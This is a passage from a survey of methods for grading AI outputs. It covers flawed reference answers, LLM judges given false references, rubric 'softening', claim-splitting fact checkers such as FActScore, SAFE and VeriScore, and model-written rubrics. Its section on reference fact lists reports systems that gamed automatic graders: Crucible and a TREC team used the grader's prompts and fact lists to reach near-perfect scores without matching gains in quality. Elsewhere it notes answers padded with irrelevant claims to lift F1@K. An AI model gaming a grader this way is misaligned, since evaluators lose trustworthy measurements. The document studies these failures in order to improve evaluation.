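Experts can't check thousands of reference answers by hand. Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*, use models' results to decide which questions an expert should look at first. They start from the assumption behind any average score, that all the questions measure the same ability:

chance that a model gets a question right = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(model's ability − question's difficulty))

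If the questions all measure the same ability, a model that does well on one should tend to do well on the others, so results on any two questions should never be negatively correlated. A wrong reference answer breaks this pattern because strong models are marked wrong for giving the right answer, while weaker models are sometimes marked right for making the same mistake as the reference.

For each of nine benchmarks, Truong and colleagues gave experts the 50 questions that fitted the pattern worst. On the benchmark where the method worked best, the experts found real flaws in 84% of them. These flaws include more than wrong reference answers. A separate check of the first 100 questions in GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, found about 30 flawed ones. Roughly 28 of these had grading faults, such as accepting "$7" but rejecting "$7.00". Only about one had a wrong reference answer, and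 one was ambiguous.

The method works best with results from 60 to 80 models made by at least ten organisations. It can't detect an error that strong models share with the reference, because their answers would be marked correct and the question would look normal.

*Rubricon* (Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar test to the items on a grading list. It deletes a criterion if a weaker model meets it over 10 percentage points more often than a stronger model does. Deletion is risky when the criterion is a reference fact, because the stronger model may have omitted something true. A person should check the fact before deleting it.

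People should also repair the reference facts. *AI-Enabled Quality Assurance for Multiple-Choice Assessment Items* (2026) describes an experiment in which language models rewrote flawed TruthfulQA questions and an automatic checker found new flaws in 56–68% of the rewrites. These flaws were in how the questions were written, but a model that rewrites reference facts could introduce new errors in the same way.

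### When the judge disagrees with the reference

In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) tested what judges do when they know the right answer but are given a wrong reference. They took 1,000 questions from each of three existing datasets and 452 from a fourth, and replaced the reference answers with false ones. For "Who is Mowgli's main enemy in *The Jungle Book*?", they changed the reference from Shere Khan to Bing Russell.

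Each question had two sentence-length answers, one matching the original reference and one matching the false one. The judges graded each answer against both references. Under the test's rules, an answer is correct if it matches the reference the judge was given, so "Bing Russell" should pass when the reference is Bing Russell.

Some of the false references were random answers of the same type, such as another person's name. Others were plausible mistakes written by GPT-5. Lee and colleagues kept only false references that conflicted with what the judges believed. The 13 judges were three GPT models, three Llama models and seven Qwen models.

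On NQ-Open, a dataset of general-knowledge questions, random false references lowered GPT-4o's accuracy from about 97% to 59%. Across all four datasets, its accuracy fell by 27 to 49 percentage points with random references and by 8 to 22 with plausible ones. GPT-5's accuracy fell by less than 3 points in every test.

The judges' own knowledge seems to cause the drop in accuracy with false references. Accuracy hardly fell when a false reference matched the judge's own mistaken answer. Larger models weren't reliably better at following the reference, but models trained to reason before answering often were. Qwen3 30B lost 28.9 points on NQ-Open with random references, while its reasoning version lost 7.2.

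Prompting helped less. Telling GPT-4o to rely only on the reference reduced its loss on the same test from 37.3 points to 22.5. Asking it to explain its reasoning first increased the loss to 40.3 but reduced the loss caused by plausible references from 13.0 points to 8.1.

#### Whether the judge was right to disagree

Lee and colleagues count every departure from the reference as a failure. That is the right standard for testing whether judges follow instructions, and for grounded tasks like those in *GroUSE*, where the documents may be deliberately absurd. But if the reference contains an unintended error, a judge that departs from it could be giving the correct grade.

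The table, from their detailed results, gives the percentage of answers that four judges accepted on NQ-Open when the reference was false. The dataset's original answers count as true.

| Judge | Random reference: true answers accepted | Random reference: false answers accepted | Plausible reference: true answers accepted | Plausible reference: false answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 8.3 | 26.8 | 3.4 | 71.2 |
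| GPT-5 | 7.4 | 98.7 | 3.0 | 99.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 25.9 | 54.3 | 12.8 | 98.4 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 35.4 | 74.9 | 26.6 | 99.3 |

GPT-4o often refused to accept a false answer that matched a random reference, but it rarely accepted the true answer either, so a system that answered correctly would usually lose the mark. GPT-4o must have rejected both answers to at least 65% of the questions.

Qwen2.5 72B accepted more of the true answers, but partly because it was lenient. It also accepted about 12% of the false answers when the reference was correct.

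Real mistakes in references are probably more like the plausible ones. When the reference contained a plausible mistake, all four judges accepted most of the false answers and rejected most of the true ones. A builder therefore can't count on the judge's knowledge to correct the reference, and GPT-5, the judge that followed instructions best, would carry nearly every reference error into its grades.

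A judge that overrides the reference also makes the grade harder to interpret, because nobody can tell which standard it used for a given answer. It is safer for the judge to grade by the reference and separately flag any reference that seems wrong, so that a person can check it. Truong and colleagues tried something similar with OpenAI's o1 model on the 100 GSM8K questions. They found that 98% of its flags were correct, though nearly all the flaws were in the grading rather than in the reference answers.

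Following the reference is a reasonable default as long as most references are correct. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* found that a judge given only the references seldom accepts a wrong short answer.

### Criteria that require one solution

A correct reference can still lead a grader to reject good answers, because it shows only one way to do the task. *Beyond Unit Tests* (Hajizada, Ansari and Di Caro, 2026) addresses this problem in a machine-learning course. Students submitted notebooks that combined code, graphs and written analysis, and a language model graded them with a rubric based on the instructor's solution.

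Their running example has three linked questions about a model that uses features such as the number of bedrooms. The student removes one feature and justifies the choice, retrains the model and reports how the error changed, and then compares the two models. Several features would be reasonable to remove, and the right answer to the last question depends on which one the student chose.

The system first writes criteria from the instructor's solution. A second step, which Hajizada and colleagues call softening, keeps the points for each criterion but rewrites any wording tied to that solution.

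| Criterion based on the instructor's solution | Criterion after softening |
|---|---|
| Remove the number of bedrooms | Remove any feature, with a coherent justification |
| Prepare the data with a tool called StandardScaler | Use any equivalent preparation |
| Report a particular error value | Report results consistent with the student's own run |

An instructor then reviews the rubric. The grading model normally isn't given the original solution, since the solution might lead it to require the same approach from everyone. It grades linked questions together, so it can check the final comparison against the feature the student actually removed.

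Hajizada and colleagues report that softening let students get credit for equivalent ways of plotting, encoding and preparing data. But they didn't grade the same notebooks with and without it, so we don't know how many marks it changed or whether it also gave credit for weak work. The step can be turned off, so this would be easy to test.

Their other results are for the whole system. On five homework submissions, it agreed more closely with each of two instructors (Cohen's kappa of 0.87 and 0.84) than the instructors did with each other (0.77). On 171 older lab submissions, its marks differed from the staff's by an average of about 4% to 20% of the maximum, depending on the assignment.

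Softening also leaves more to the judge's discretion, because it is harder to decide whether a justification is coherent than to check whether a student removed the number of bedrooms. Questions that asked students to interpret their results remained the main source of uncertainty.

Another approach is to use a more flexible rubric alongside the strict checklist. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating AI Grading on Real-World Handwritten College Mathematics*, graded each calculus solution both ways and kept the higher score. On the harder quizzes they tested, this score was closer to teaching assistants' marks than the score from either rubric alone. Taking the higher score can only raise a mark, so each rubric alone must have been too strict for some solutions. If either rubric were too generous, the same rule would keep the inflated scores.

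Experts disagree about how flexible a grader should be. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) includes a Thai bar-exam answer that reached the right conclusion without naming the decisive section of the law. One examiner gave it 1 for leaving the section out. Two others gave it 7 and 8, and one of them noted that the section was implicit in the reasoning. Three language models gave it 5.5 or 6. When a reference names the section, graders can still disagree about whether a good answer must name it too.

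*SoK* (Nagl, 2026), a review of methods for grading law exams, finds that credit for defensible alternative solutions is one of the areas with the weakest evidence. A builder can gather such evidence by having experts write correct answers that take a different approach from the reference, then checking whether the grader accepts them.

### Systems built around the reference facts

Some systems that write reports now start by listing the facts a good report should contain, then find a sentence for each one. This can produce better reports, but if a grader uses a similar list, the system may score well because it has predicted the list.

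*Insider Knowledge* tests how much a system could gain from this. It uses 19 report requests from a 2024 TREC evaluation and a collection of ten million documents in Chinese, Russian and Persian. For each request, assessors read relevant documents in the original languages and wrote about 10 to 20 facts as questions with answers. They did this without a language model, so any overlap with a system's list couldn't come from the same model drafting both. An automatic grader, AutoARGUE, used Llama 3.3 70B to look for these facts in the reports and check the citations.

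The researchers built a system called Crucible with AutoARGUE's measures in mind. They compared it with three others:

- GPTResearcher, which passes the top search results to a language model
- GINGER, which also works from lists of facts but was designed for a different evaluation
- BulletPoints, one of the best systems in the original evaluation

Crucible scored at least 16% higher than GINGER on every measure, and up to 100% higher on some. Its researchers attribute this to knowledge of the evaluation, but the two systems differ in other ways, so the comparison can't isolate the cause.

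The researchers got clearer evidence by letting Crucible use parts of the grader that a developer wouldn't normally have, then comparing each modified version with the basic one.

| What Crucible could use | Result |
|---|---|
| The grader's prompt for checking citations | Citation support rose by 18–20% |
| The grader's prompt for finding facts | Facts per sentence rose by 11–140%, but coverage usually fell |
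| The assessors' list of facts | Coverage rose by 44–59% |
| The list and the prompts | Coverage, facts per sentence, relevance and citation support all reached 0.97–0.99 |

The researchers don't regard the near-perfect scores as a real achievement. When they read two reports on the same topic, one from the basic system and one from a version with the list and prompts, they disagreed about which had more relevant facts. The basic report had more figures on court cases and settlements, while the other identified the companies and people more clearly. They compared only one pair of reports, and the readers weren't independent, but their disagreement doesn't fit with a large improvement in quality.

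Once a system has seen the reference's list of facts, its coverage of that list is no longer a fair estimate of its coverage of all the relevant facts. If the reference lists ten of twenty relevant facts, a system that works from the list can cover those ten and none of the others, so its coverage is 1.00 against the reference and 0.50 against the full set.

In the experiment, the researchers gave Crucible the whole list, so the near-perfect scores show the worst case. But the basic version guessed some of the assessors' facts without the list. For a report on lawsuits over the weedkiller Roundup, it generated the question of how much a court had ordered Bayer to pay Dewayne Johnson, which was also on the assessors' list. Guessing should be easier when a language model drafts the reference list, and shared origins may also have inflated some FactRBench scores.

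Later results suggest that when a team knows the grader's prompts, the grades can hide differences between systems. In a 2025 TREC evaluation that used AutoARGUE, one team filtered with the grader's own prompt, which raised citation support from 0.83 to 0.99, and all its filtered versions scored between 0.97 and 0.99. In another TREC evaluation, where people checked the citations, the same team's versions ranged from 0.59 to 0.80. Only the human checks separated the versions clearly, although the tasks were different, so the scores aren't directly comparable.

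High agreement with human rankings doesn't rule this problem out. *DoGMaTiQ* cites an analysis of 75 systems in which automatic and human rankings had a Kendall's tau of 0.89 overall but only 0.51 among the top 20. Weak systems are easy to tell apart from strong ones, so they raise the overall figure. A builder usually needs to compare strong systems, which are also the most likely to have adopted ideas from the grader.

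Using the same language model to write and grade answers isn't always a problem. *Eval-Pair Matrix* (2026) had judges check whether answers contradicted a set of documents. It compared judges on the same answers and found no evidence that judges were more lenient toward answers written by their own model. The documents set a fixed standard, which may leave less room for favouritism.

*DoGMaTiQ* reports that its automatic fact lists withstood a test with Crucible. Its researchers used Claude to write the facts from documents, while Crucible used Llama. Several of them also worked on *Insider Knowledge*, so an independent test would be stronger evidence. Keeping the list and prompts secret until developers have submitted their systems also helps, but a system could still guess the facts.

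## Checking the answer's own claims against outside evidence

A builder who doesn't trust any of the available references can have the grader check an answer's claims against outside evidence. No model answer then limits what can earn credit, so the claim that pedestrians may still cross the Marle Bridge could earn credit if a search confirmed it. But the grader treats the search results as correct, just as it would a reference.

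### Split, clarify, search, decide

Suppose an answer contains the sentence "It closed on 3 March after inspectors found cracks, but pedestrians may still use it." The usual method has four steps:

1. **Split.** A model turns the sentence into three claims, about the date, the cracks and the pedestrians.
2. **Clarify.** "Pedestrians may still use it" becomes "Pedestrians may still use the Marle Bridge", because nobody can look up "it". Researchers call this step decontextualisation.
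3. **Search.** The grader looks up each claim in a search engine or a fixed collection such as Wikipedia, and keeps the passages that match best.
4. **Decide.** A judge reads the claim with the passages and labels it supported or not supported. Some graders have a third label for claims that the evidence contradicts.

The grade is the answer's precision.

In *FActScore*, Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) applied this method to biographies. They asked three systems to write about 183 people who have Wikipedia pages. A model listed the claims in each biography, annotators corrected the list, and other annotators checked each claim against Wikipedia. Whole sentences would have been too large a unit, because 40% of ChatGPT's sentences mixed supported and unsupported claims. ChatGPT scored 58.3%, and Perplexity's system, which could search the web, scored 71.5%. The checking cost about $4 per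 biography, so Min and colleagues also built automatic versions. The best one for each system came within two percentage points of the human score.

SAFE, which Jerry Wei and colleagues introduced in 2024, uses Google Search instead of Wikipedia, so it can grade answers on many more topics. It clarifies claims in a separate step, mainly by replacing pronouns and vague references, and then drops claims that aren't relevant to the question. Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024) objected that FActScore and SAFE assume every claim can be checked, which is untrue of opinions and advice. Their grader, VeriScore, extracts only claims that evidence could confirm or refute.

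Later methods arrange the steps differently. In *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification*, Magomere, Kochkina and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to find the checkable part of a sentence, rewrite it to stand alone, note relations such as cause and time, and only then split it. VeriFastScore, as *ElementCheck* (2026) describes it, saves time by extracting and checking all the claims in about one pass. *EAVer* (2026) uses one agent for every step. The agent groups claims by the person or thing they concern, and searches for evidence on a group unless it is highly confident about every claim in it.

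In the bridge example, checking against complete and accurate search results would give Answer A a precision of 7/8 and Answer B 5/6. Against the faulty reference, they scored 4/8 and 6/6. The method therefore ranks Answer A, the better answer, first without anyone having to find and fix the errors in the reference.

### No list of omissions

Like Zhang's answer-side judges, a grader that works this way has no list of what the answer should have included.

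Liu and colleagues' VeriFact study includes the question of why English isn't the official language of the United States. Llama 3.1 70B replied that English is the most widely spoken language but that the country has no federally mandated official language. Every claim passed, so precision was 100%. The reply doesn't explain why, and it covered 33.72% of FactRBench's reference facts. That seems high for one sentence. If the figure is a simple share, the judge must have matched at least 29 reference facts, so the list probably contains duplicates.

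The trade-off can be less obvious in a longer answer. Min and colleagues give an example of an accurate biography of Mary I of England that ends with her being declared illegitimate and leaves out how she returned to the line of succession and became queen. They recommend reporting precision alongside the average number of claims and the share of questions that a model declined to answer.

#### A number in place of a list

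SAFE uses a target number of facts, K, to estimate coverage. *FactCorrector* (2026) restates the formula:

coverage at K = min(supported claims ÷ K, 1)

Combining this figure with precision gives F1@K. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) justifies using it on the grounds that nobody can define the complete set of expected facts for an open question. But K only stands in for the number of facts in that set and doesn't specify which facts belong in it.

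Two invented questions about the Marle Bridge show the problem. The first asks why the bridge is closed and what to do about it, and the second asks for its full history. Ten facts are relevant to the first question and eighty to the second. K is 20 for both, and every claim in the answers is true.

| Question | Answer | Relevant facts covered | Coverage at K = 20 | F1@20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closure | All ten relevant facts | 10/10 = 1.00 | 10/20 = 0.50 | 0.67 |
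| Closure | Four relevant facts and sixteen about the bridge's architecture | 4/10 = 0.40 | 20/20 = 1.00 | 1.00 |
| History | Twenty relevant facts | 20/80 = 0.25 | 20/20 = 1.00 | 1.00 |

The complete answer gets the lowest score, and its writer could raise the score only by adding material nobody asked for. The history gets full marks even though it omits three-quarters of the relevant facts. Setting K to 10 for the first question and 80 for the second would correct the scores in the first and third rows but not the second, because the formula counts any supported claim, whether or not it helps answer the question.

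Jafari and colleagues call such targets brittle, since the right number depends on the question and on how much detail the person wants. The choice of target can also change scores. *HalluLens* (2025) reports that GPT-4 Turbo's F1@K on SAFE's test questions falls from 95.0 to 66.4 when K rises from 64 to 178.

Many evaluations set K to a median from the models they are testing, so a model's score depends on which other models are in the test. Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) found in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* that changing the set of models could move F1@K by more than 0.1 for identical answers. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) describes VeriScore's K as the median number of supported claims, while *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025) describes it as the median number of extracted claims. The latter paper calls K a "semi-arbitrary constant" and reports the number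 of supported claims instead. That number is easier to interpret, but it also rises with padding.

Padding is common. Amatya and colleagues used VeriScore to grade biographies from several versions of Llama 3.1 8B. For each version that wrote at length, 178 to 223 of the 490 biographies contained supported claims that were irrelevant to the request. Giving no credit for irrelevant claims lowered precision by 4 to 7 percentage points on biographies and 11 to 15 on more varied instructions. These drops probably overstate the effect of padding, because the relevance filter was too strict. When two annotators checked a sample, they agreed with 99% of its decisions to keep a claim but only 55% of its decisions to remove one.

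### What splitting loses

A claim's meaning can also change when a grader extracts it from the answer. One answer in the VeriFact study discusses what would happen to the price of gold if demand for gold jewellery disappeared. SAFE extracted the claim that the price "could drop by 20-50% or more" without that condition, so the search checks a prediction the answer never made.

Liu and colleagues measured how often this happens. They took 14 prompts from real users, collected answers from GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.1 8B, and had SAFE split them into 451 facts. Four annotators checked every fact for two kinds of fault:

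- An **incomplete fact** needs more context to be understood correctly. The annotators found that 12.68% were incomplete, or about 57 facts. Of these, 51% had lost a condition, 38% had an ambiguous name or reference, and 6% made a comparison without saying with what.
- A **missing fact** is a relation in time or between cause and effect that none of the extracted facts expresses. There were 1.24 of these per answer, compared with an average of 24.5 extracted facts.

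Replacing pronouns, as SAFE does, can't restore a lost condition, so VeriFact adds a repair step. Three language models check for both kinds of fault, and a model then rewrites any fact that at least one of them flags. Many flags are false alarms, but Liu and colleagues accept these because rewriting a complete fact should do little harm.

On a second set of answers, VeriFact's repair step reduced the share of incomplete facts from SAFE's 56.7% to 22.5%, and the number of missing facts per answer from 1.22 to 0.76. GPT-4o counted these errors with the same prompt it had used as one of VeriFact's three fault-finders, which could bias the counts in VeriFact's favour. However, a version of VeriFact without GPT-4o had 26.3% incomplete facts and 0.76 missing facts per answer, so this bias can't explain most of the gain.

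#### How often the verdict changes

Liu and colleagues also used this second set to test whether incomplete facts affect the grade. It has 1,168 facts from answers they chose because SAFE's facts were often faulty. People repaired the incomplete facts, and the same automatic checker judged each one before and after. The verdict changed for 24.9% of the repaired facts. After repair, far fewer were supported and many more were contradicted, so the incomplete facts had made the answers look more accurate than they were.

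The 24.9% is a share of the repaired facts only. If it also applied to the 12.68% in the first set, repair would change the verdict on about 3% of all the facts there. That could change the result of a close comparison, but it wouldn't make most scores meaningless. Some of the changes may be noise, because an automatic checker doesn't always give the same verdict twice. Noise alone wouldn't explain why so many verdicts changed in the same direction, though.

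#### A study that found almost no errors

A more recent check seems to contradict these results. Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs*, had Gemini 2.5 Flash split 15 answers into 410 claims. Two of the researchers compared the claims with the answers and found 409 (99.8%) faithful.

| | VeriFact's annotation | Check by Bouchard and colleagues |
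|---|---|---|
| Answers | Replies to varied user prompts | Biographies, and facts about elements, scientific laws, nerves and mountains |
| What did the splitting | SAFE's extractor | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
| Misstates the answer | Not reported | 1 of 410 (0.2%) |
| Can't be understood alone | 12.68% of 451 | 13 of 410 (3.2%) |
| Missing per answer | 1.24 relations | 0.2 claims |

The 99.8% means that the splitter's claims almost never misrepresented the answer, but they could still leave out context they needed. The closest match to VeriFact's 12.68% is the 3.2% of claims that a reader couldn't understand alone, which is still much lower. The difference may come partly from a better splitter and partly from the texts. "The mountain is 4,000 metres high" has no condition to lose, while an answer about what might happen to the price of gold is true only under certain conditions. A builder should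 therefore test the splitter on the kind of answers that will be graded.

#### How finely to split

Another problem with keeping every condition attached to its claim is that one wrong condition makes the whole claim fail. *TriQua* (Liu, Thoma and Rettinger, 2026) gives the example that France has a population of 64.5 million as of 2026, excluding overseas departments. VeriScore keeps this as one claim, so the whole claim would fail if the year were wrong. TriQua stores the population as the core of the claim and the year and the exclusion as two qualifiers, so the claim would score 2/3 if only the year were wrong.

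Partial credit makes sense if the rest of the claim is still true without the faulty part, but less so for the gold example, where the prediction means little without its condition. In a test on 157 biographies, TriQua's scores differed from the human scores by an average of 7.9 to 8.5 points, depending on the judge, and VeriScore's by 8.7 to 9.0. The improvement is small, but biographies probably contain few of the complex claims TriQua is designed for.

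Splitting very finely also gives the judge more chances to make a mistake. Magomere and colleagues tested several splitters on sentences that people had labelled, counting a sentence as supported only if all its pieces were. On ChatGPT's sentences, FActScore's prompt produced about 11 pieces per sentence and VeriScore's about 3. The F1 score, averaged over supported and unsupported sentences, was 73.7 with FActScore's prompt and 82.8 with VeriScore's. If a judge wrongly rejected 5% of true pieces, independently of one another, a true sentence would pass 86% of the time with three pieces but only 57% with eleven.

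### The evidence source as a hidden reference

A claim can pass only if the search returns something that supports it. Suppose a search about the Marle Bridge returns only the text that served as the faulty reference. The precision scores then go back to 4/8 for Answer A and 6/6 for Answer B, even though the grader is nominally reference-free.

Min and colleagues acknowledge this dependence by defining precision relative to a source that users trust, and by treating a claim as supported or unsupported by that source rather than as simply true or false. When they examined 30 of Perplexity's unsupported claims, they classed 23.3% as errors that became apparent only after reading a whole Wikipedia page, often because the page didn't mention something it should have if the claim were true. One of these claims was that the actress Julia Faye appeared in the 1934 film *Cleopatra*. The lack of a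 mention in Wikipedia is fairly good evidence against a film role, but much weaker evidence against another claim in the group, that the actor Kang Ji-hwan had donated to charities.

In another case, annotators rejected the claim that Zamfir Arbore had worked for the newspaper *Românul*. Wikipedia does support it, but on the newspaper's page instead of Arbore's.

#### One model, very different scores

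Three studies graded biographies by some of the same models with different evidence.

| Model | Evidence for each claim | Precision | Study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Ten web search results | 35% | Amatya and colleagues |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Passages from the person's Wikipedia article | About 15% | Amatya and colleagues |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Wikipedia documents retrieved for the question | 8% | Jafari and colleagues |
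| GPT-4o-mini | Wikipedia documents retrieved for the question | 13% | Jafari and colleagues |
| GPT-4o-mini | Text of the person's Wikipedia article | 65% | Bouchard and colleagues |

The studies also used different judges, splitting prompts and sets of people, and Bouchard and colleagues left out subjective claims, so the evidence used can't account for every difference in the table. The first two rows are the cleanest comparison because they come from one study that rechecked the same claims against a different source. The Wikipedia passages supported only two-fifths of the claims that the web search had supported, and switching sources also changed the ranking of the models.

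*FactAlign* (2024) reports that the source made little difference. When a search of Wikipedia replaced Google Search in SAFE, the numbers of supported claims from the two versions had a correlation of 0.93, and the numbers of unsupported claims had a correlation of 0.82. But the correlation can be high even when precision drops a lot, if one source supports fewer claims in every answer. A search of Wikipedia can also find facts outside the subject's own article, such as Arbore's job. A builder who wants to change the source should compare both the average scores and the ranking on the same answers.

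#### Wrong rejections

Even when the search finds the right passage, the judge may not recognise it. Two of the researchers on the Amatya study labelled 300 claims without seeing VeriScore's verdicts. Where the two agreed with each other, VeriScore was right about 97% of the claims it had accepted but only 65% of those it had rejected. If these rates held for the 35% precision in the first row of the table, the corrected figure would be about 57%:

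0.35 × 0.97 + 0.65 × 0.35 = 0.57

Amatya and colleagues counted a claim as unsupported if the evidence didn't settle it. The correction therefore covers support that VeriScore overlooked, but not true claims for which the search found nothing useful. Including those would raise the figure further. As with reference-only judges of short answers, an acceptance is much more trustworthy than a rejection.

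#### Old pages and skipped searches

Evidence also goes out of date. FactRBench stores the web pages it uses so that researchers can grade new models against the same evidence. This makes scores comparable, but the stored pages don't reflect later changes. Llama's reply about English got a perfect precision score when checked against stored pages. In March 2025, an executive order made English the official language of the United States, so a grader that searches the web now should reject the reply's main claim.

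*EAVer* skips the search for claims it rates with high confidence, so it checks those claims only against what the judge model has already learned. Min and colleagues tested an extreme version of this in 2023 by having ChatGPT check claims without any evidence. It estimated the precision of its own biographies at 90.1%, when the human figure was 58.3%. With passages from Wikipedia, its estimate fell to 65.1%. Current models know more, and *EAVer* still searches when confidence is lower, but a false claim would still pass if the writer and the judge had both learned it as true.

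A builder can show what evidence a score rests on by saving the passages behind each verdict and reporting the shares of claims that are supported, contradicted, or without clear evidence. VeriFact already uses these three labels, although its precision score combines the last two. A person can then look up a sample of the claims without clear evidence. If most are true, the builder needs a better source of evidence before using the score to compare models.

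## Writing criteria without a reference answer

Checking claims against outside evidence does not give the grader a list of what the answer should contain. Another reference-free method provides one by having a model write a rubric from the question, and sometimes source documents, before grading starts. GAMUT's rubrics began similarly, as drafts a model wrote based on web searches.

### From a question to a rubric

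Dhole and Agichtein (2026), in *RubricRAG*, give a typical prompt. It tells the model to act as a physician, read a health question, and list what a good reply should do and what it must avoid. Good behaviour gets positive points and bad behaviour gets negative points. A judge then answers yes or no for each criterion:

score = total points of the criteria marked "yes" ÷ total of the positive points

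The question about the Marle Bridge closure shows how the two kinds of rubric can differ. The criteria in this table are invented.

| Written from the faulty reference | Written from the question alone |
|---|---|
| Says that inspectors found cracks in two girders | Explains why the bridge is closed |
| Gives September as the month of reopening | Says when the bridge will reopen |
| Gives £4 million as the cost of the repair | None |
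| Says that the county ordered the closure | None |
| None | Says whether pedestrians may cross |
| None | Says how bus routes have changed |

The reference would also produce criteria for the closing date and the ban on motor vehicles. On those six criteria, Answer A scores 4/6 and Answer B 6/6. On the four equally weighted criteria written from the question, A scores 4/4 and B 2/4, so the better answer now ranks first. But the criterion about reopening doesn't specify a month, so a judge that can't tell which month is right can check only that an answer gives one, and would pass both A's "November" and B's "September".

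Real rubrics mix criteria that state facts with criteria that don't. *GenRubric* (Chen, Li et al., 2026) includes a model's rubric for a question about the Taj Mahal and carbon dating. Some of its criteria state facts, such as an upper limit of about 50,000 years for carbon dating. Another deducts eight points for factual errors about the Taj Mahal but lists no facts, so the judge has to know them.

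A reference answer supplies details the model might not work out for itself. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a patient with too much acid in the blood. The reference calculates a full bicarbonate dose of 780 mEq but recommends giving about 150 mEq in the first four hours, and the rubric requires that figure. If the reference were wrong, the rubric would require the wrong dose.

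A short reference contributes much less. For a question about how well boric acid dissolves in two liquids, the reference is one sentence naming the better solvent. Only one of the rubric's seven criteria restates that sentence, so the model must have based the other six on the question and its own knowledge.

### Errors that the criteria don't mention

Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Rubrics Fail*, tested rubrics on 490 pairs of correct and incorrect answers to medical questions. They used one generic rubric for all questions, broad criteria written for each question, and specific criteria written with access to background text about the right answer. With more specific criteria, the results depended less on which model did the grading.

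Much of the specific rubrics' accuracy came from the criteria that stated facts. On the hardest pairs, these rubrics scored the correct answer higher 79% of the time, counting each tie as half. Without those criteria, this fell to 66%, and the share of ties rose from 3.6% to 39%.

Criteria written by experts have the same weakness. OpenAI's HealthBench has 5,000 health conversations with criteria written by physicians. Farrow and colleagues planted one error at a time in answers to 500 of these conversations. The original answer scored higher than the altered one only 60% of the time, counting ties as half, and a tie was the most common result. Grading with these criteria was better at catching advice to wait when a patient needed urgent care than at catching wrong doses, which are hard to anticipate.

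For 380 of the tied pairs, they also checked the answers' claims with a simplified version of SAFE. It flagged the planted error in about 78% of those pairs. However, it also flagged claims in 55% of the original answers, and nobody checked whether those claims were false. A rubric and a claim check can therefore each catch some problems the other misses, but someone needs to review the flagged claims.

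### Two training experiments

The most direct comparisons of rubrics written with and without a reference come from using them to train models. A model writes several answers to a question, a judge scores them using a rubric, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Researchers then test the trained models. The test results are indirect evidence about grading, partly because a model can learn to exploit a rubric.

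Gunjal and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 7B, a small model, on about 3,500 HealthBench questions and tested it on 1,000 others. In each version, the judge gave the whole answer a single score.

| What the judge had besides the question and answer | HealthBench score after training |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 23.9% |
| The reference answer | 31.7% |
| A rubric written without a reference answer | 32.0% |
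| A rubric written with a reference answer | 35.9% |
| A rubric written by physicians | 34.8% |

Using a reference answer to write the rubric raised the score by 3.9 points. The rubric written without one did about as well as direct comparison with the reference answer. Gunjal and colleagues say that even their weakest question-specific rubrics did significantly better than direct comparison, but the difference was only 0.3 points.

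A better rubric writer can make up for part of the advantage lost without a reference. In a separate comparison without references, o3-mini's rubrics led to a score of 32.4% and GPT-4o's to 34.2%. With references, o3-mini's rubrics led to 35.9%, so switching to GPT-4o closed about half the gap. Small differences may be noise, though, since rubrics from a 7B Qwen model led to a slightly higher score than those from a 32B one.

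Li, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *ARES*, trained Qwen3 4B on about 100,000 questions that a model had written from web documents. The same model wrote each question's rubric together with a reference answer, so this experiment compares two ways of using a reference. They tested the trained models on seven benchmarks, including HealthBench and IFEval, which checks whether a model follows explicit instructions about things like length and format. The last column is calculated from their results.

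| What the judge had | HealthBench | IFEval | Average of all seven | Average without IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rubric or reference | 44.43 | 34.20 | 49.53 | 52.08 |
| The same general criteria for every question | 45.97 | 45.66 | 51.79 | 52.81 |
| The reference answer | 50.13 | 10.54 | 46.25 | 52.20 |
| A question-specific rubric | 41.45 | 54.88 | 52.69 | 52.32 |

Direct comparison with the reference answer gave the best HealthBench score but by far the worst IFEval score. A judge that looks for similar content may overlook a broken word limit. Li and colleagues conclude that question-specific rubrics are more robust across tasks, but that conclusion depends almost entirely on IFEval. Without IFEval, the two methods have nearly the same average, and general criteria do slightly better than both.

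The two studies also got opposite results on HealthBench. Rubrics written with a reference beat direct comparison by 4.2 points in the first study and lost to it by 8.7 in the second. Gunjal and colleagues trained on HealthBench's own questions, while only about 14% of the questions in *ARES* were medical. The judge in *ARES* also scored each criterion separately. Either difference could explain the opposite results, but neither study tested them.

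### How many of the experts' criteria models find

*RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compared model-written criteria with human-written ones for 1,147 requests. The annotators wrote 2 to 10 yes-or-no criteria for each request without seeing any answers, so they had no reference answer either.

CheckEval recovered 53.8% of the human criteria, the most of the five methods tested. Starting from broad criteria chosen by people probably helped it. OpenRubric came second at 47.5%, with lists that averaged 15 criteria.

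The models often missed criteria about whether a request could be met. One person asked what the savings would be on "120000 for 30 year", without giving an interest rate. The human criteria required the answer to ask for the missing information, while the model's checked the arithmetic. The model's rubric therefore favoured an answer that assumed a 3% rate over one that asked for the rate.

Each request came with two answers, and people had preferred one of them. Gemini 3 Pro chose the preferred answer 57.3% of the time without a rubric, 60.4% with its own criteria and 82.5% with the human ones. Across seven judges, switching from their own criteria to the human ones raised this rate by 22 to 28 percentage points. The gap would probably be smaller on ordinary requests, because Zhang and colleagues selected difficult pairs, including some where the worse answer was longer or better formatted.

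Writing more rubrics didn't help. GPT-4o-mini's accuracy was 48.0% with four sampled rubrics per request and 46.8% with 32. By contrast, Gemini 3 Flash reached 75.4% with two human criteria per request.

#### Finding criteria and choosing them

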